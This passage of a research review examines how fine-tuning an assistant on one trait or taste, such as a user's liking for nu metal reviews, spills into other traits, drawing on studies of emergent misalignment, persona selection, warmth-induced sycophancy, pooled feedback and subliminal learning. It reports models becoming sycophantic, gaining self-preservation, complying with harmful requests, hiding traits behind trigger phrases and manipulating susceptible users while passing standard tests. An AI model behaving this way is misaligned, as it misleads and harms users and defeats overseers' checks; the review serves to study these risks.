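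| What the model learns to say | If unpopularity is the cause | If a perverse character is | If unhelpfulness is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, admitted sheepishly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unpopular tastes, when the user asks for one | Yes | No | No |
| Praise for funeral doom on a doom-metal forum | Yes | No | No |
| Praise for Taylor Swift on the same forum | No | Yes | Yes |

Woodruff's mild answers don't cover the first row, because a calm statement that recorder solos are pleasant can be deadpan, which is arguably more provocative than enthusiasm. The sheepish version matters because it is the only one of the four that would distinguish a perverse character from an unhelpful one.

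A third commenter suggested testing a tuned model on opinions that are unpopular but sensible. When asked for its own examples, Claude said that "follow your passion" is overrated career advice. A taste-trained model that agrees may have learned to be unpopular in general, while one that starts telling everyone to follow their passion may have learned to give bad advice. In a variation on this test, Hunter plans to teach a model an invented taboo, such as never discussing certain colours, and then train it to swear. If the model then broke the invented taboo too, it would have learned to break rules in general, because the people who swear in its pretraining data aren't known for discussing forbidden colours.

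So far, the non-dual answers, the dialect model and the effect of the "evil" instruction together make the second explanation seem more likely to me.

 None of the three is strong alone, and the third explanation fits the original insecure-code results just as well.

### What carries over to a personal model

Woodruff's models stated their own tastes when asked open questions, whereas Ruth's assistant would write admiring reviews because she asks for them. The insecure-code control suggests that such a request makes a large difference to whether training causes misbehaviour. Both the perverse-character and the unhelpfulness explanations predict that her tuning would be safer than Woodruff's, because praising nu metal for a nu metal newsletter is neither provocative nor useless. Only the first explanation predicts trouble. Her tuning would become riskier if her reward model learned to favour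 responses in which the assistant says it loves the band.

These models also learned by imitating fixed answers, whereas a personal model might learn from rewards or preference pairs. RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks, would somewhat limit how far the assistant changes. But if Ruth keeps rejecting polite, balanced drafts, DPO directly trains the assistant away from writing them, and politeness and balance are part of its usual character. None of these experiments shows which effect would be larger. A small dataset doesn't guarantee safety either, since Bostock used only 200 examples.

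The test questions may also have exaggerated the effect. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when test prompts resembled the training data in format, and *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports the same for prompts with a similar underlying structure. Woodruff trained a model on open questions about its preferences and tested it partly on open questions about its wishes and opinions. Ruth's training prompts would be requests for album reviews, so any spillover might appear first in other reviews and recommendations, and less in answers to questions about what the assistant would do as ruler of the world.

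Those eight questions are also designed to reveal malice, so they could miss a personal model that misbehaves without it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example showed behaviour that suited its setting, but the models carried that behaviour into settings where it was inappropriate. On tests about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. An assistant that has learned to find something to admire in every nu metal album could likewise find something to admire in Ruth's plan to skip her blood-pressure tablets, yet still answer pleasantly when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

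## Why does training one trait change others?

Woodruff taught models a single taste and tested for only one type of harm. To find out why spillover happens, researchers need to train many traits separately and check how each one affects all the others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 traits, including cooperation, humility, sycophancy, narcissism, risk-taking and several approaches to ethics.

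They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small assistant from Alibaba; Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same model before its assistant training; and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a larger assistant from Nvidia. To strengthen a trait, the researchers told a model to show it, put eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuned an adapter on 50 example answers, or used reinforcement learning to reward answers that showed it. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on every trait, with at least 100 test questions per trait. The researchers had replaced questions that brought out several traits at once.

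### How far the untrained traits moved

The study doesn't report changes in points out of 100, because a move from 1 to 5 can matter more than one from 50 to 54. It converts each judge's score s to

logit((s + 0.5) / 101), where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

This stretches the two ends of the scale. The researchers average the result over a trait's test questions and divide by the standard deviation across questions and models, so a change of 1 means the trait moved by one standard deviation. For example, if the standard deviation were 2, a change of +0.84 would raise an answer's score from 10 to about 38, or from 50 to about 85.

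In the typical run, the untrained traits moved about a quarter as much as the trained one (the median ratio was 0.27). Stronger training on the target trait tended to move the others further. The ratio ignores the direction of each change, so it includes some random variation, and some of the traits are closely related, such as power-seeking and self-preservation. Even so, this much movement across 23 other traits seems unlikely to be due to chance.

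The table shows the largest increases in worrying traits after supervised fine-tuning on harmless-sounding ones. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Trained trait | Trait that also rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
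| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Harmful requests here are requests for help harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group. The cooperation result is the strangest, because the same training made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user, by 0.52 each. These are the biggest effects among many pairs of traits, and each model had only one training run per trait, so some are probably overestimates. However, the effects went in the same direction in all three models.

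The trait called certainty may be more relevant to someone like Ruth, who likes blunt replies. Training models to state and defend their positions confidently lowered agreeableness by 2.2, a larger change than any in the table. Ruth might like that, and a less agreeable assistant might also be less likely to tell her she can skip her tablets, though the study doesn't report whether confidence training reduced sycophancy.

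### Training on a score

Hunter and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs most closely resemble training an assistant on a personalized reward model. The runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the judge's score for the trait, whereas a personalized system would use the score from Ruth's reward model.

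Training on rewards caused about as much spillover as training on examples, relative to the change in the trained trait. The median ratio of spillover to that change was between 0.20 and 0.31 for each of the four methods. But the two kinds of training often moved different traits. Hunter and colleagues compared them using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Spillover from GRPO correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from supervised fine-tuning, while GRPO runs on different models correlated with each other at 0.63.

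The table above and Woodruff's results both came from supervised fine-tuning, so they are only a rough guide to what Ruth's rewards would do. With GRPO, if rewarding trait A raised trait B, rewarding B often raised A as well. Predictions based on this symmetry had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual spillover, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. To check in advance whether rewarding generosity to unfashionable albums might raise sycophancy, a developer could reward a test model for sycophancy and see whether it also became more generous to those albums.

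These runs still differ from real personalization. The judge scored thousands of answers against the same written description of the trait, while Ruth's reward model would have to infer her taste from a few choices.

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found spillover from a much simpler reward. They trained a model to maximize its winnings in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The opponent was cooperative, so the model learned to exploit it. Afterwards the model was also more selfish in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money, and on questionnaires about narcissism and concern for others.

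One of Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits, "caring about aesthetics", concerns taste. A model scores highly if it treats beauty and elegance as real qualities and judges them confidently, instead of replying that it's all subjective. Every method they tried raised this trait. They show its effects on other traits only as colours in a chart for Qwen3.5-9B, without numbers. They single out some harmless traits for raising worrying ones, but this isn't one of them.

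That is mildly reassuring for Ruth, whose assistant would have to learn to praise albums without hedging. But the trait is a willingness to judge, whatever the verdict. A model could score highly by confidently admiring Mozart, so the result can't show whether training on an unpopular taste has worse effects than training on a popular one.

### The part that any training causes

Some of this spillover may have little to do with the trait being trained. To check, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on neutral datasets, which resembled the trait datasets but weren't meant to teach any trait. They also calculated each trait's average change across the runs that trained something else. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

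| Trait | After neutral training | Average after training other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Cares about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 across the three models, but in Qwen3.5-9B, training on a trait raised it by 0.56 on average. Much of the rise may therefore have nothing to do with cooperation. Training on cooperation also lowered caring about the user by 0.52, which is less than the average fall in Qwen3.5-9B.

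On average, the changes also moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model. Traits that were stronger in the base model tended to rise and weaker ones tended to fall, with a correlation of 0.88. Part of this could be a general pull towards the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for that. They think almost any further training can undo some of the character from the developer's assistant training.

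However, neutral training had a much smaller effect than training on other traits, and its changes matched the direction of the base model less well (0.43), so "any training" isn't quite the right description. Perhaps a model loses more of its assistant character when it learns to depart from that character, in whatever direction. If so, even though there is nothing wrong with Ruth's taste, teaching an assistant to be blunt, archaic and partisan about nu metal would make it lose more of that character than teaching it to write ordinary reviews.

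An earlier version of the experiment found something similar in model activations. The researchers trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, and measured how the average activations changed on neutral prompts. All 24 changes, even those for traits that look like opposites, pointed at least partly the same way, and a shared direction accounted for about half of the size of each one.

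The source of the training answers also affects how a model's traits change. When Hunter and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, its traits moved towards Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for answers from GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for answers from Nemotron, which is no better than chance. If a developer had another language model write archaic album reviews to train Ruth's adapter, the adapter could pick up some of that model's character as well as the archaic style.

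### What warmth brings with it

Many users want a warm style, and researchers have tested its side effects more thoroughly than those of most traits. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote assistants' replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the size of the dataset as 3,667 pairs of messages.

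The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

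Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style ("direct, concise and emotionally neutral"). Depending on the model and the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

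Fine-tuning itself therefore can't explain the errors, at least in this experiment. The result is also good news for Ruth, because the cold style sounds a lot like the blunt replies she wants. The admiring album reviews are more of a concern because they share some of the approving language that the warmth training taught. If Ruth's reward model gives higher scores to approval in general, her assistant might become more approving of her plans as well.

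Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the cause is how people write. People who are trying to be kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting the other person. A model trained on human text would learn that warm language and this kind of tact occur together, so strengthening one would strengthen the other. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects in the earlier version of the study.

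It is less clear whether warmth also makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues found similar refusal rates before and after training. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports mixed results with four smaller models. Warmth training modelled on Ibrahim and colleagues' method made two of the four comply with direct harmful requests more often. On a second test, which included attempts to trick the model, only one did worse than before. Training on another dataset, of conversations about feelings, had a bigger effect and raised one model's compliance with direct requests from 40% to 75%.

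Cheung and Yang then changed the training conversations so that the users were more sceptical and confrontational, and the assistant replied warmly but calmed things down. After this training, all four models still sounded warmer than the originals but complied with fewer harmful requests. Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth itself isn't the problem. In ordinary conversations, warm replies nearly always go along with the user, so training on them teaches both habits.

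Their scoring method makes the improvement hard to judge. It counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". A model that has learned to calm people down probably apologizes often, so some of its answers would be counted as harmless even though they went on to help with a harmful request. Still, it is plausible that spillover in general happens because training examples teach more than their intended trait. Hunter and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for their own results, because no natural answer expresses just one trait. Ruth's choices could have the same problem. If every draft she picks is admiring and none disagrees with her, the training data has no examples of an assistant doing both.

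### Predicting which traits will move

Spillover would be much less of a problem if developers could predict it. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting the effects of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the rank correlation between each forecast and the actual changes.

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
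| The average change from training other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the definitions and test questions | 0.35 |
| Neutral training | 0.34 |
| How traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

A system prompt is the easiest useful way to predict how training will change other traits. Before training anything for Ruth, a developer could tell the assistant to write the way she likes and measure its other traits. However, a forecast that ignores the trained trait and assumes the average change is just as accurate. Models' own predictions of how training would change them were also poor.

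Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to use a model's internal activations to predict spillover. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained separate models on 49 of them, using SFT and DPO. For DPO, which is closer to learning from Ruth's picks, they collected 4,000 preference pairs per value from existing datasets. They repeated this with four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

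To test the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A model's score for a value, a, is the average degree to which its actions follow that value, from 0 to 1. If training on another value changes the score to a′, the transfer G is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on honesty. If training it to be patient raises this to 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If the score falls to 0.3, G is −0.5, because the model has lost half of its original score.

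The simplest forecast compares written descriptions of the values. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and similar descriptions get similar lists. The similarity of two descriptions barely predicted transfer between the values, with a correlation of 0.05. The activation-based forecasts instead used answers that supported or opposed each value. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answers is called the value's persona vector. How closely two of these vectors pointed in the same direction predicted transfer with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for any measure of this type was about 0.89, because two values have the same similarity in both directions, but transfer between them can differ by direction.

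Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns of behaviour that affect transfer but that descriptions leave out. Another of their tests supports this. Applying the same kind of text comparison to example answers instead of descriptions improved the forecasts substantially, though the activations still gave better ones. Descriptions are still useful, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.35 in the other study by reasoning about definitions and test questions, but two traits with similar names can call for quite different behaviour.

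A developer who knew only that Ruth likes "blunt, archaic and generous" writing would therefore have little idea what else might change. The developer could learn more from answers she had chosen and rejected. Liu and colleagues studied only values that a developer wants an assistant to have, so nobody has shown that the method works for tastes.

The combination of traits also matters. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on random sets of six values, then inserted an answer that went against those values into the conversation. Models whose six values had similar vectors were more likely to return to them afterwards (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions made no reliable difference. This suggests that an assistant might keep Ruth's preferences less well if bluntness and generosity have dissimilar vectors.

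Training on good values also has mixed side effects. Liu and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who found that training on various beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic. They also cite Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), who found that training on some positive traits improved behaviour across a range of tests.

### Choosing among characters

The best-known explanation for spillover is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which training selects among characters learned in pretraining. Each answer the assistant is trained to give should therefore also shift its other traits toward those of the sort of person who would give that answer.

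One of their examples is close to Ruth's case. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Nobody had trained it on political geography, but a person who used those bird names probably lived then.

The explanation also fits the game-playing model that became selfish in other settings and the warm models that avoided contradicting people. Hunter and colleagues found some broader support for it. Across all their runs, traits tended to change in three groups that partly resemble those in human personality. The first group is narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user move in the opposite direction to punitiveness. The third is humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

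But the theory poorly predicts the effects of training on cooperation. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, whereas this training lowered both traits. Human psychology also suggests that training a model to be narcissistic or power-seeking should make it much less humble, but its humility barely fell. The theory also doesn't explain why training on examples of a trait has such different side effects from rewarding the same trait. Hunter and colleagues call the theory "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

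A defender of the theory could reply that the 50 cooperative answers portray a different sort of person, perhaps one who goes along with any request. That may be true, but once the results are known, someone can nearly always think of a character who fits them, so a harder test is to name the character beforehand. When Hunter and colleagues told Claude to base its forecasts on this theory, the forecasts were not clearly better than those it made without any theory. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model covers.

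### Looking for the character inside the model

If training selects a character, the model's activations should contain some trace of it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how OpenAI's researchers looked for one in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each active only on certain kinds of text. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most. Then they strengthened or weakened these features to see which affected behaviour.

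The most powerful feature was one the researchers named "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between behaviours because the experiments showed that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

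They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information about a character than a written example does. Yet in its reasoning, the model sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona". Apparently the reward alone could easily lead the model to adopt a misaligned character, which matters for any system that trains on personal scores.

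These findings all concern training on bad answers, though. The method can identify the features behind a change only during or after training, so it doesn't show in advance which features a new taste would strengthen. Training a model to like nu metal might affect the toxic feature, a harmless feature for music fans, or neither.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns a lasting disposition from such data, not a collection of mistakes. A latent variable is one that researchers can't observe directly but that influences many things they can. To test this, they fine-tuned two models on answers that a model wrote to everyday questions while playing an evil, sycophantic or untruthful character. For comparison, they trained others on advice that was simply incorrect.

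Training on the evil character caused much more misalignment than training on the incorrect advice. It left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while the incorrect advice lowered them. A character learned from questions about one subject, such as health, also appeared in answers about careers or car maintenance. Sycophancy and untruthfulness carried over more strongly than evil. Training could also tie a character to a trigger phrase, so that the model seemed normal when the phrase was absent.

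The incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in these models, but OpenAI's researchers found that it caused a lot in GPT-4o. The two teams used different models, so it's hard to tell how general either result is. The bigger limitation is that Su and colleagues mostly show one trait spreading to new subjects. That would explain how an assistant that flatters Ruth about her newsletter might come to flatter her about her health, but not why training on cooperation should make a model more punitive.

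### Losing the difference between characters

Training might also damage a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared versions of four models that were trained on insecure code, trained on secure code, or left alone. Each version answered every question in a morality questionnaire ten times in each of 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants.

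After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme ratings. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question in the same role, and the researchers' measure of consistency fell by 75% on average. The models could still follow instructions and did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so this wasn't a general loss of ability.

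Costa and Vicente argue that selecting a nastier character can't fully explain these results. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they weren't playing a role. They also examined one model's activations in 1,000 different roles. After training on insecure code, the activations differed between roles along fewer directions, especially in the final layers. Moving every role in the same direction, such as towards toxicity, would not have this effect. But the change was small in most layers, and the comparison used only one training run of each kind.

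Training on secure code also lowered consistency by 60% on average, so most of the loss occurred even without harmful training data. In a further test, with gentler training on one of the four models and a smaller related model, good medical advice lowered consistency by 26%, compared with 38–47% for three harmful datasets. These results fit Hunter and colleagues' finding that a model can lose some of its assistant character whatever it learns.

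This explanation predicts that a model will become cruder and less steady but, unlike the others, doesn't predict which traits will rise or fall. It can be true at the same time as persona selection. In Ruth's case, the model might blur two existing characters rather than develop a new one. If she asked for a gushing review from an archaic narrator and then for plain advice about her blood pressure, some of the narrator's enthusiasm might carry over into the advice.

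## Can one user's feedback change the assistant that others get?

Suppose training on admiring album reviews does make Ruth's assistant too enthusiastic about her other plans. If that change is stored in a private adapter, it can reach other users only through something they share with her. The table lists four ways this could happen.

| Route | What users share | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
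| Pooled feedback | One assistant trained on everyone's ratings | Some users' ratings reward a trait that others don't want, and no other part of the training offsets it |
| User codes | One assistant that reads a code for each user | Training on Ruth's code also changes the answers under other codes |
| Merged adapters | One adapter made from many users' adapters | Ruth's changes survive the merge or combine with other people's |
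| Reused answers | A later model trained on answers written for Ruth | The answers pass on her assistant's traits despite the developer's filters |

### Ratings that everyone shares

The best-known failure of pooled feedback happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term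 feedback.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, suggests why ratings might favour flattery. Users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so a reward model trained on their ratings learned to score such language highly. The developers stopped training directly on this signal and used it only to help rank drafts.

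OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as a reason to delay them.

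The new version's character changed for everyone, including people who had never rated an answer. OpenAI had used the ratings to train one assistant for all users, so this is evidence about pooled feedback rather than personal models. The taste that spread was also a common one, for agreeable answers, whereas the worry about Ruth is that an unusual taste might spread. OpenAI concluded that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

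Ruth's ratings would be a tiny share of such a pool, but that protects strangers only on subjects that other people also rate. If she supplied 300 of the 400 ratings for nu metal reviews, a pooled reward model would mostly learn her opinion of them. Someone who deliberately tries to change a shared model can have a wider effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user's votes could change what a model told everyone, though the effect was usually weaker in open-ended answers.

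### Goblins outside their personality

A user code is supposed to prevent this by identifying whose taste the assistant should follow. ChatGPT had a similar feature for groups of users, which let people choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language, and OpenAI trained the model with a reward for following the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers with these words tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them.

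Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which implies that goblins were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI found that, despite this concentration, mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. For example, if the rate under Nerdy doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate elsewhere might double from 0.05% to 0.1%.

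The habit also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins.

This is the closest real case to a minority taste spreading to other users. However, it concerns a verbal habit, and OpenAI doesn't say whether broader traits such as honesty or flattery also changed.

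In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of leakage in controlled experiments. They trained 120 versions of two small models, each on one of four behaviours (including mentioning goblins) under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how often the behaviour appeared under other prompts. Behaviours trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those trained under more unusual prompts often did not spread.

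The researchers propose that a default persona influences all the roles a model plays. Under this explanation, training with a prompt that brings out something close to the default changes what all the roles share. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt with those under no added prompt. In one of the models, the effects of training tended to spread less widely when the prompt was further from the default, with a correlation of 0.72.

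A user code might be an arbitrary string, which Zhao and colleagues also tested. They trained a model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the system prompt "The session number is 849172." This prompt hardly confined the behaviour, since the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with it and 48.8% of the time with other prompts. When the researchers also penalized changes to the model's answers under its default prompt, those rates were 68.8% and 3.3%.

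The session number probably failed because every training example contained it, so the model never saw how to behave without it. Su and colleagues did confine bad traits to a trigger phrase, but they trained each trait on 500 bad examples with the phrase and 500 good ones without it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learned to reveal private information only after a trigger word.

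A shared assistant also learns from other users' data, which should help keep Ruth's taste out of the answers they get. But Su and colleagues' good examples answered the same prompts as the bad ones, and few other people ask for nu metal reviews. The assistant would therefore have the least evidence about how to answer other users on the subjects where Ruth's feedback is most unusual.

Codes can also fail in other ways. If a reward model doesn't use them, as Kim and Kim found with variational preference learning, Ruth's choices go into a single shared reward again. And when the codes represent tastes, people with similar tastes get similar codes, so someone who likes blunt replies, as Ruth does, might also get her "thou". Arbitrary keys avoid this overlap but may not work with large numbers of users. In *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025), keys kept a few people's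 sandwich orders separate in one robot's network, and performance stayed steady up to about 16 users.

Further training can also weaken the separation. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins under its default prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. Its sycophancy was only 7.4 percentage points higher under the training prompt than elsewhere, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. So a developer who had checked that Ruth's code worked would need to check again after retraining the shared assistant.

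### Harm that stays with one user

Even if Ruth's feedback affects only her own answers, those answers can still harm her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen in a shared model. They trained a small assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling or drug use. Some, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others preferred sound advice.

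The assistant saw notes about each user's history and character. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it to answer more as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of them and less as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth. When every user was gameable, it learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others.

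In that experiment, the notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In one variation with an irrelevant clue, where the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned the bad behaviour even faster.

In another variation, half of the users were gameable and the starting information was identical for both groups, so the assistant had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. The harmful behaviour in the second group is a form of cross-user leakage, because the assistant learned it from gameable users' ratings and then used it with people who didn't reward it.

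Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original assistant and the one trained with 2% gameable users. The tests didn't include the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. An average over all users would also have hidden most of it, because the overall rate would have been only 2% even if the assistant had mistreated every gameable user and nobody else.

These experiments used a small, now old model and simulated the users with language models. Later evidence from real products supports only part of the result. The GPT-4o episode and *CharacterFlywheel* suggest that real users' ratings can reward flattery, but neither shows an assistant singling out susceptible people.

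Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, because training can then fit one person's weaknesses more closely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but warns of a similar risk, that a system with information about a user's vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them and gradually change what the user wants. If Ruth rewarded her assistant for agreeing that she could skip her tablets, a private adapter would keep that behavior from spreading to other users' assistants but would not protect Ruth from it.

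### Combining adapters

A developer might merge many users' adapters into one to save storage. If the merge is a simple average of 100 adapters, Ruth's changes keep only a hundredth of their original strength, unless many of the others change the model in similar ways.

The result also depends on whether the developer averages each adapter's product BA or its two matrices separately. If the developer averages two users' B matrices and A matrices separately, the merged adapter adds

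¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂).

The two middle terms weren't in either user's adapter, so the merged model might do things that neither person's assistant did. Averaging the finished products avoids these terms, but changes in different layers can still interact.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways the originals did not. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way to combine adapters, says that merging can make behaviour harder to trace to its source. If other users began to get "thou" in their answers, for example, the developer might not know whose adapter to remove. Both warnings are general, and it's unclear how much of one person's taste would survive a merge.

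### Answers that pass on hidden traits

The habit of mentioning goblins may also have spread through reused answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which some rewarded answers containing the habit become fine-tuning data, and the next model learns it from them. Filtering out answers with creature words can interrupt this loop, but some traits can pass between models through data that doesn't mention them.

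Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by telling it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated prompts. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those answers, which makes the student more likely to favour cats when asked about animals. This can happen even when the answers are sequences of numbers and the researchers have filtered out any references to the trait.

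Cloud and colleagues' theory relies on the two models having the same origin. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any given prompt, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

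Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher therefore moves the student at least partly in the direction of Δ whenever their outputs differ, whatever the prompt is about. If the student had started with different weights, its J would be different and the overlap could be negative.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared origin matters. Small student models were trained on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and the researchers then measured the probability that each student would name that animal. The table shows how many students had a higher probability than every control student, and the typical increase among those students.

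| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is much stronger when the two models share an origin, but it can occur when they don't. At least for small models and simple preferences, these results count against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the two models must have the same starting weights.

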